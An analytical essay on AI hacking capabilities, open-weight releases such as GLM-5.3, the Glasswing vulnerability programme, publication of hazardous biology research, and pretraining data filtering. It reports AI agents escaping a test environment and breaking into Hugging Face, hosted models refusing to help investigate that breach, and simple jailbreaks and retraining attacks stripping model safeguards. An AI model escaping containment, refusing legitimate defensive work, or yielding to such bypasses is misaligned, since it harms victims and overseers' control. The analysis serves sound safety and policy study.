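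By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic gave examples of fixes but did not say how many of these vulnerabilities the partners had fixed in total. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These companies own the code and can pay people to repair it.

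### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Much of the internet also runs on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, separately from the work that produced the partners' 10,000 findings. The results of Anthropic's scans up to 22 May are much better documented than the partners' findings.

| What had happened by 22 May | High or critical flaws |
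|---|---|
| Mythos Preview had flagged them | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| They had turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| They had turned out to be real and this serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports without waiting for a check. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers had fixed 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws they had been told about, including less serious ones.

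Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. It also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepts that many models on general sale can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos has a bigger advantage in finding the most sophisticated ones and turning them into attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute supports this claim. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

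Anthropic had reasonable explanations for the low number of fixes. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But several told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report more slowly. Anthropic's average repair time of two weeks is less encouraging than it sounds, because it covers only flaws that have been repaired, and the easy ones were probably repaired first.

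By late summer the 90 days should have run out for everything reported by 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public records when the project was almost five months old. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings. Its disclosure ledger listed 202 as fixed, but its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 2,500 of the findings, or about a tenth, and they had fixed between 8% and 17% of those.

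Some of those findings will turn out to be nothing. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of the reports in the ledger, more than were listed as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but the figures are Anthropic's own. The number of flaws found is therefore probably a bad measure of how much safer Glasswing made anyone.

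### The Kimi K3 tests

Kimi K3 was the first open model to worry officials after Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI made it available on its servers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it in between and published their results on 23 July. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights at that point, though neither institute could have forced a company in Beijing to do so.

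The results were fairly reassuring. Kimi K3 failed to write a complete exploit. On average, it got only about halfway through the simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32. However, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single set of tasks.

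In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited the Kimi K3 result as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of one model, but three weeks after the test another company released the next leading open model, which could write complete exploits.

### Two weeks in August

On Friday 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. In its description of the model, Z.ai acknowledged that these skills developed faster than expected and that the largest gains came "further up the exploitation chain",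 meaning in turning a flaw into an attack (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Z.ai used the two weeks to run safety tests and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Ordinary subscribers could already use it on Z.ai's servers, from $18 a month. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

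The 14-day delay was too short to help defenders much. Software makers usually take about 100 days to fix a reported flaw, so few could have found one and distributed a fix in that time. Z.ai had enough time to test its own safeguards, but users would be able to change them. Z.ai acknowledged at the time that it would have no control over how people modified the model.

Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, while it was still holding back the main one. The smaller model has 320 billion weights and a permissive MIT licence. Anthropic later tested it, and in one session it turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the run took eight hours and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. One success with a known flaw does not show that the small model is as dangerous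 as the large one, but if Z.ai was worried about exploits, it was odd to delay only the large model.

The main weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. GLM-5.2 had an MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the new licence allows people to run the model privately, fine-tune it and use it commercially. Organisations need a security review only if their annual revenue is above $10 billion and they want to offer the model to others as a service.

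That condition covers companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already have security departments and reputations to protect. It does not require a review for small hosting companies or people who download the file without telling anyone. The licence may improve how the largest hosts run GLM-5.3, but it does not address the users Z.ai cited as its reason for waiting.

### How well GLM-5.3 attacks software

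CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic published one on 29 September. The two assessments and Z.ai's own figures give three quite different results on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

| Tester | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Z.ai's reported score | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
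| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only, every attempt | 50 of 410 (12.2%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (13.7%) |

Vonk explains that the last two rows look so different because a model that usually gets halfway to an exploit does well under CAISI's rules but scores nothing under Anthropic's. Both testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

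Anthropic and CAISI were also asking different questions. Anthropic wanted to know whether outsiders now had what it had withheld in April. They more or less did, since a difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be chance. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American model available in September, which was far ahead. Companies with access to the best models therefore still had an advantage, but it depended on using those models before attackers used GLM-5.3. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on a combined measure, which agrees well with Anthropic's result because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a little over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

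In a second Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview did so in 6. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic thinks the newer models have crossed a threshold, although four successes are limited evidence for that. A researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

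Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques that failed against Claude, and Vonk reports that altered versions of the model were online within days of release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But CAISI, which does not sell models, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far.

In later tests, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

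### Whether the attacks came

On 6 October, 39 days after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had happened. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Lambert also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. In Lambert's view, this would have accelerated hacking, which was already a problem. Lambert argued that advocates of restricting open models had predicted unprecedented harm, and that their prediction was failing.

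Some of them did make strong predictions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic was more careful, warning that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

How much 39 days without a reported attack can tell us depends on how many attacks one expected and how many of them anyone would trace to a model. As an invented example, suppose GLM-5.3 made one serious attack a month possible, and investigators publicly traced one in five to the model within those 39 days. The chance of hearing about none would be 77%. If the model made ten a month possible, the chance would be only about 7%. This example suggests that the lack of reports was decent evidence against a sudden, large increase in attacks, but almost no evidence against a small,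 steady number of them.

One in five may also be generous. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with a provider, and the attack code may not show which model wrote it. When criminals misuse Claude, Anthropic can search its logs. An open model can therefore look safer than a hosted one only because people discover less of its misuse.

A rush of announcements about critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, in what people called Black October. They covered GitLab, which many companies use to store their code, and a flaw known as PHP2Shell. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals after a large theft. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument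 but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and turbulent period that software companies were entering.

Lambert was right to reopen the question, but the October figures did not settle it. They counted published vulnerabilities rather than attacks, and that count would be expected to surge if defenders had started searching with better tools. Some of the vulnerabilities may have come from Glasswing or similar programmes, whose findings become public months after discovery. The figures could therefore mean that the defence was working or that it was failing. To tell which, one would need to know how many of the flaws attackers had used before owners installed the fixes.

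The individual incidents do not point clearly to GLM-5.3 either, and none is a serious attack that investigators have publicly traced to the model. Lambert treats the October disclosures as a sign of how AI models in general are affecting security, and gives little weight to the Binance theft because the cryptocurrency industry has a very long history of hacks. Axios reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but that was in mid-August, before the weights were released.

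If little happened in September, that is equally compatible with Lambert being right about April and with Anthropic having been right to wait. When GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Fable 5 had been on sale for nearly three. Such models might be less dangerous than people feared, or the most important companies might already have fixed their worst flaws. Publishing Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work.

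### The breach at Hugging Face

One serious intrusion that summer did come from known AI models, but they were closed models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment while the company was evaluating them on ExploitGym, and broke into Hugging Face. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, because the company that held them was running the agents itself.

Hosted models then refused to help Hugging Face investigate, probably because examining a breach means giving a model attack code and traces of the intrusion, which can look like preparing an attack. Nobody could stop Hugging Face from using its own copy of GLM-5.2, or withdraw that copy partway through the investigation. This is probably the best argument for open weights as a defensive tool, since an organisation under attack can't wait for a provider to reconsider.

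Hugging Face managed with the earlier model, which was far worse at writing exploits, so its experience doesn't show that Z.ai had to publish GLM-5.3. Reading the traces of an attack presumably takes different skills from carrying one out, and defenders may need the strongest open model less often than they need one that doesn't refuse their requests.

Providers can also reduce refusals without publishing anything. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use the company's models with some safeguards removed. A company that signed up in advance might have avoided Hugging Face's problem. But most organisations don't expect to be attacked soon, and a small one may not know such a programme exists. Defenders who use it also still depend on the provider's judgment and on the service staying available, neither of which was guaranteed in the summer of 2026.

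Z.ai also presented GLM-5.3 as a defensive tool and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This service is useful, but Z.ai can provide it from its own servers. The scans are therefore a reason to build the model and give defenders access to it, but the only reason to release the weights is the independence that Hugging Face had.

### What 143 days bought

The head start seems to have been most useful to organisations that could both find and fix flaws. Mozilla, the clearest case, had finished its 271 repairs months before GLM-5.3 was released, and Firefox updates itself on most people's computers. Other large software companies probably benefited in the same way, though Anthropic has not published the totals that would confirm it. Enterprise customers also used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says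 they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

Open-source projects gained much less. The 202 or 421 repairs that Garrity found matter because a single library can be inside billions of devices. One repaired flaw, in an encryption library called wolfSSL, would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. But most of what Mythos Preview flagged in these projects was still unchecked when GLM-5.3 came out, and attackers could now look for the same flaws. Some defenders had finished within weeks, while these projects had barely started. More time would have helped the projects only if somebody had also paid for more people to check reports and write fixes.

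Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to study the gap between a fix and its installation. They built a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But Firefox had benefited greatly from Glasswing, and the example shows that even a fast, well-funded defender leaves attackers some time.

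No one knows how often different models find the same flaws, either. If GLM-5.3 mostly rediscovers what Mythos Preview found in spring, every repair from Glasswing leaves the people who download GLM-5.3 with fewer flaws to exploit. If it mostly finds other flaws, defenders could fix everything on Anthropic's list and remain exposed. There is a little evidence for each possibility. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them, so different searchers do find some of the same flaws. But GLM-5.3 found new flaws in a popular browser after defenders had been searching with a comparable model for nearly half a year.

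Researchers could measure this at fairly low cost by running GLM-5.3 on the April and August versions of the same 100 programs, with the same budget for each, and counting the working attacks. A large drop from April to August would mean that the defenders' work over those months, including Glasswing, had made the programs harder to attack with the model that outsiders got. If the counts were about the same, the 143 days would have delayed attackers but left them with nearly as many vulnerabilities to find.

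## Publishing research that could be misused

In April 2026 Anthropic could announce that Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on software and still let only selected defenders use it, because knowing that such a model exists doesn't give anyone access to it. Scientists with a dangerous result often have less to hold back, because if the method is simple enough, a skilled reader may be able to reproduce the result from the paper's title alone.

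### Data, ideas and attention

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists more than 30 kinds, from weapon blueprints to spoilers, and three of them matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a well-prepared reader can turn into a working method without the details. Sometimes the idea is only that something can be done. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. There are countless ways to attempt harm and most fail, so an expert who explains which ones are worth worrying about narrows an attacker's search.

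Authors can deal with a data hazard by leaving the data out of the paper, but they can't leave out a hazardous idea when it is the finding. Trying to contain an attention hazard can make it worse, since an adversary who learns that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. People who warn about dangers face this problem too. Bostrom admits that studying catastrophic risks could do more harm than good, though he hopes it doesn't.

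Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. Calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to suppress it, because much useful knowledge is hazardous to some degree, including most of what doctors know about poisons.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams with US government funding wanted to know whether it could become able to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Both altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Kawaoka's version was a hybrid with another flu strain and killed none of the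 ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the H5N1 papers. In 2005 the board had approved two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. This time it advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) calls this step unprecedented.

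The advice treated the finding separately from the data. Health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which had been uncertain, and they could learn this without being told how to make the virus. Anyone hoping to make such a virus would learn it too, but Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so only the data could still be withheld.

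The journals agreed to consider cutting material from the papers if the government found a way to give the full details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. Officials said in December that they would try to set up a secure system, but by March they had given up on having it ready in time. GBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains the main legal obstacle. Export controls restrict the sharing of information that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share it freely. The two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to limit who could read their papers, so they could not freely send them to colleagues abroad. When the board met again, the government needed special licences to let the foreign experts in the room read paper copies, which the experts had to hand back.

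At that meeting, on 29 and 30 March 2012, the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, not when they caught it from each other. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains in birds. The majority also feared that countries where H5N1 was circulating would cooperate less if the United States appeared to be hiding useful findings.

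The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted its benefit, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous strain quickly enough to stop it spreading.

It is unclear how much the lack of a system for selective sharing affected the vote. The board's written reasons are mostly about the science. But one of its members, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, told reporters that the government had ruled out sharing the details with only some people, which apparently left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Redaction would then have kept the details from the laboratories that were supposed to benefit. The irreversible decision to publish therefore depended partly on the lack of a secure and lawful way to send documents. In the same written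 findings, the board urged the government to build a system for selective sharing quickly, because it expected more dangerous results soon. Both papers came out by the end of June.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, with Seth Lederman, published an account of building the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and the same method would probably work for both. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Only two laboratories in the world are allowed to keep the virus, and hardly anyone is now immune to it.

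In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018), who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that the greatest danger came from publishing the horsepox research rather than from a possible laboratory accident. University safety officers had approved the work, but such reviews are mainly meant to protect staff and neighbours. Inglesby adds that the researchers could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without publishing how they made it.

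Noyce and Evans defended their horsepox work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They argued that talented scientists could already have worked out the method from earlier papers, and that carrying it out still takes advanced training, insider knowledge and uncommon equipment. Four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at the researchers' request. Noyce and Evans would rather governments controlled the technology's products, as Canada does by making it a crime to possess the smallpox virus. *Synthetic viruses*, a commentary by the academic editor who handled the horsepox paper, also argues that the paper did not much change the risk from smallpox.

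Others disagree about how much was new. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the synthesis of such viruses as something scientists had considered infeasible until then, and the published protocol as one that many molecular biologists could follow. Even if every step was already in the literature, someone still had to find and combine the steps without knowing whether the result would work, and the paper removed that doubt. The defence that little was new also weakens the case for publishing, because a paper with nothing new for a bad actor can't be very informative for other scientists. The obstacles that Noyce and Evans relied on may also shrink while the paper stays in print. By their own figures, the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

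The promised benefit was a safer smallpox vaccine. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* finds that this benefit depends on four assumptions made by Tonix, the vaccine's developer, whose chief executive was Lederman. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its sample of horsepox, so the researchers may not have needed to make the virus. Noyce and Evans do mention commercial freedom as another advantage of making it themselves.

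News of the work had reached the press in July 2017, six months before the paper appeared, so the journal could no longer contain the idea. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) blames media coverage for spelling out what the methods implied, which is an attention hazard. But the attention also led the US government and DNA manufacturers to consider how to strengthen their checks on orders.

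Inglesby thinks journals are a poor last line of defence, because authors need only one that is willing to publish. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since the most lenient journal decides whether the paper appears. Inglesby would hold the main review before an experiment starts or receives funding, while the dangerous result does not yet exist.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop a line of research early. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned against making mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but natural life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to recognise it, so it might spread unchecked among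 people, animals and plants. Nobody could make one yet, and they thought it would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They said research on mirror molecules for medicines could continue.

The group deliberately published an idea hazard, with a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. This seems to have been a sensible gamble. The people closest to making a mirror bacterium were well-intentioned academic scientists, including one of the article's lead authors, Kate Adamala, who had worked towards a mirror cell and stopped. A public warning could persuade such people, and a terrorist could not have used it in 2024. Evans and Noyce, by contrast, had actually synthesised a pox virus, which showed that it could be done.

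Publishing a warning about mirror cells is a gamble that they will stay difficult to make. A government with a secret weapons programme can read the warning too, and the article will still be available if making a mirror cell becomes easy in 2045. It would be reckless to publish a similar warning about a danger that a graduate student could produce next month. It would be better to tell the few people who can build a defence first, and everyone else later.

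### Toxins that screening software missed

Two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, took this quieter route with a problem they found in 2023. The software that screens DNA orders looks for known dangerous sequences, but AI protein-design programs can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. Horvitz and Wittmann wanted to know whether the software would recognise a toxin rewritten this way.

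Researchers used open-source design programs to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, including the poison ricin, and ran them through DNA screening software, which often failed to flag them. They did not make any of the variants. In an early test with ricin, nearly all of the variants got past screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one screening program flagged only about 23% of the toxic variants, though some other programs did better.

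The team told the companies and worked with them in confidence for ten months to improve the software. It published the study in *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use. Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72% after the upgrades. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives 97% because it counts only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. The higher figure is more relevant because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless, but its accuracy depends on the predictions.

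The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall made a similar point in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Nobody had made the proteins to see whether they were toxic, and making them might break treaties against biological weapons. Researchers have since tried the method on harmless proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) write that the results suggest current design programs may not be able to produce a protein that both works and gets past the improved software. They then put the software through a harder test, and it mostly passed. But they expect it to become less effective as design programs improve, and want new software that predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known ones.

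Some people in the industry are less worried. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, told Michigan Public that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, and that the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA may be close to zero. This is good evidence that such attempts are rare, but weaker evidence that they never happen, because screening software might have missed a disguised order for most of those ten years.

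### Who may see the data

The *Science* paper left out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, stores them and controls access. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to working software, and approved users sign agreements requiring secrecy. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Under the terms, IBBIS may declassify the material when the risk falls, and another organisation may take over if IBBIS closes.

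This system is close to what NSABB had asked for 13 years earlier, and Horvitz believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed one like it before. Microsoft's account does not cover how the system handles export controls, which blocked the 2012 plan. Still, Wittmann and colleagues used the system again for the data from their 2026 follow-up.

Even if IBBIS has money and a successor, the people it allows to see the data could leak them. Suppose it approves 50 users, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the data in any year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and IBBIS could not recall a leaked dataset, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. IBBIS could lower the risk by letting researchers analyse the data on its own computers and take away only the results, much as people can use a hosted model without receiving its weights.

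Other people could also recreate much of the material, because the design programs are open source. They would not know which of their variants the screening software misses, and that information is probably the most sensitive thing IBBIS holds. But it becomes less useful each time the companies improve their software. It is also of little use with the companies that don't screen orders, since a buyer there has no need to disguise anything. The secrecy may therefore have to last only a few years, which seems achievable. A recipe for a lethal virus would be much harder to protect this way, because it could stay dangerous for as long as people remain vulnerable to the virus.

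Managed access also works best when someone can identify which data are dangerous, and AI makes this harder. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) points out that a large collection of genomes may help a model acquire dangerous abilities even if it contains no regulated pathogen. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect human cells, and the model became worse at predictions about human viruses, which suggests that leaving data out can work. But biologists have shared genomes openly for decades, so a committee that started restricting them now would mostly control access to new ones.

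In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes extending tiered access from data to the AI tools themselves. A program that predicts how easily a new virus will spread can help vaccine developers, but it could also help someone design a worse virus. NTI also values managed access because it allows oversight of how people use the tools. That oversight is lost if users can download a tool and run it privately.

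### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. People argued over Fouchier's paper for months without a clear public account of what his virus did to ferrets. The clarification that the ferrets did not die when they caught it from each other came only after he had presented more data to a closed meeting of the World Health Organization in February 2012. Correcting the error did not require full publication, but it did require more readers than the board and two journals. The data at IBBIS have the same weakness, because a scientist who doubts the 97% figure has to ask permission before checking it fully.

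Secrecy can also slow the people who are building defences. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. The DNA screening study came close to this, because a small number of companies could fix most of the problem and the team told them first. Bird flu had no such group, because useful knowledge about it was spread among laboratories, hospitals and farms in many countries, and some of the people best placed to use a finding might never have appeared on an official list.

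Trump and colleagues think a developer may reasonably hold back a biological AI model until defenders have finished a specific task, such as updating the screening software. A White House order of June 2026 lets developers of models with advanced hacking skills give the government access for up to 30 days before release, but Trump and colleagues consider this too short for biology, where assessing a risk can take months. They prefer tying the delay to a task instead of a fixed date, and would require a public account of what changed, because otherwise a company could use safety as an excuse to keep competitors out. In November 2012, NSABB similarly said it might be right to delay releasing a finding until treatments or vaccines against the danger were widely available, which for some diseases could take decades.

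A long delay in publishing does little good if someone else makes the same discovery in the meantime. Two teams made H5N1 spread between ferrets at about the same time, using techniques that NSABB described as well known, so suppressing one paper would have achieved very little. Rediscovery is less likely when a result is surprising or takes unusual skill. But a journal can't easily find out who else is close without revealing what it is asking about, and a researcher who is told not to publish has a reason to claim that everyone will know soon anyway.

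Reviewing experiments before they start would avoid many of these problems, since scientists can't leak or rediscover a result that nobody has looked for. But reviewers would have to recognise the danger in a proposal, and they would sometimes stop work that would have been harmless or useful. The idea for an experiment can also be hazardous. If a panel publicly rejects a proposal as too dangerous, it reveals that somebody thought the experiment would work.

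## Safeguards that must be in the weights before release

AI developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by not training on it, just as biologists can avoid a dangerous result by not running the experiment. They have a strong reason to do so because, once the weights are public, users can run the model without the filters around it and, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, nobody can ensure that existing copies receive safety updates.

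In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues conclude that after release, only the safety training inside the model still applies. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and for Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3. Filters are still worth supplying, because they prevent accidents and stop some unsophisticated users. But further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a developer who wants lasting protection has to look for a safeguard within the model that is harder to remove.

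### Leaving the dangerous material out

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it. They compiled a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and their strictest filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. Many of these documents were harmless, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. A less strict version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and kept nearly half of them.

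The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the public version of this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering caused no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

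O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of this training, using 305 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

The protection from filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. A second safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a passage containing the answer. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. This is reassuring about single facts,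 but less so about a long project in which the model explains and combines hundreds of passages the person wouldn't understand. A model that knows nothing about a subject may also be worse at searching for information about it, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### Scarce data and plentiful data

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. The text may be harder to get. The documents and questions used in the original study came from a project that cost over $200,000, and assembling real weapons material would take rarer expertise. Much of the protection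 therefore seems to come from the scarcity of such text.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data are plentiful. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially those of retroviruses, and left them about as good at predictions about other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models, which is encouraging. But training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model. Protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write training data.

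Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that much knowledge in biology consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. A developer can remove those documents. Casper and colleagues found that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for attitudes such as toxicity, and that its effect is unknown for hacking, where attack and defence use much the same skills. Filtering would probably have done little to limit GLM-5.3's hacking ability, because Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise.

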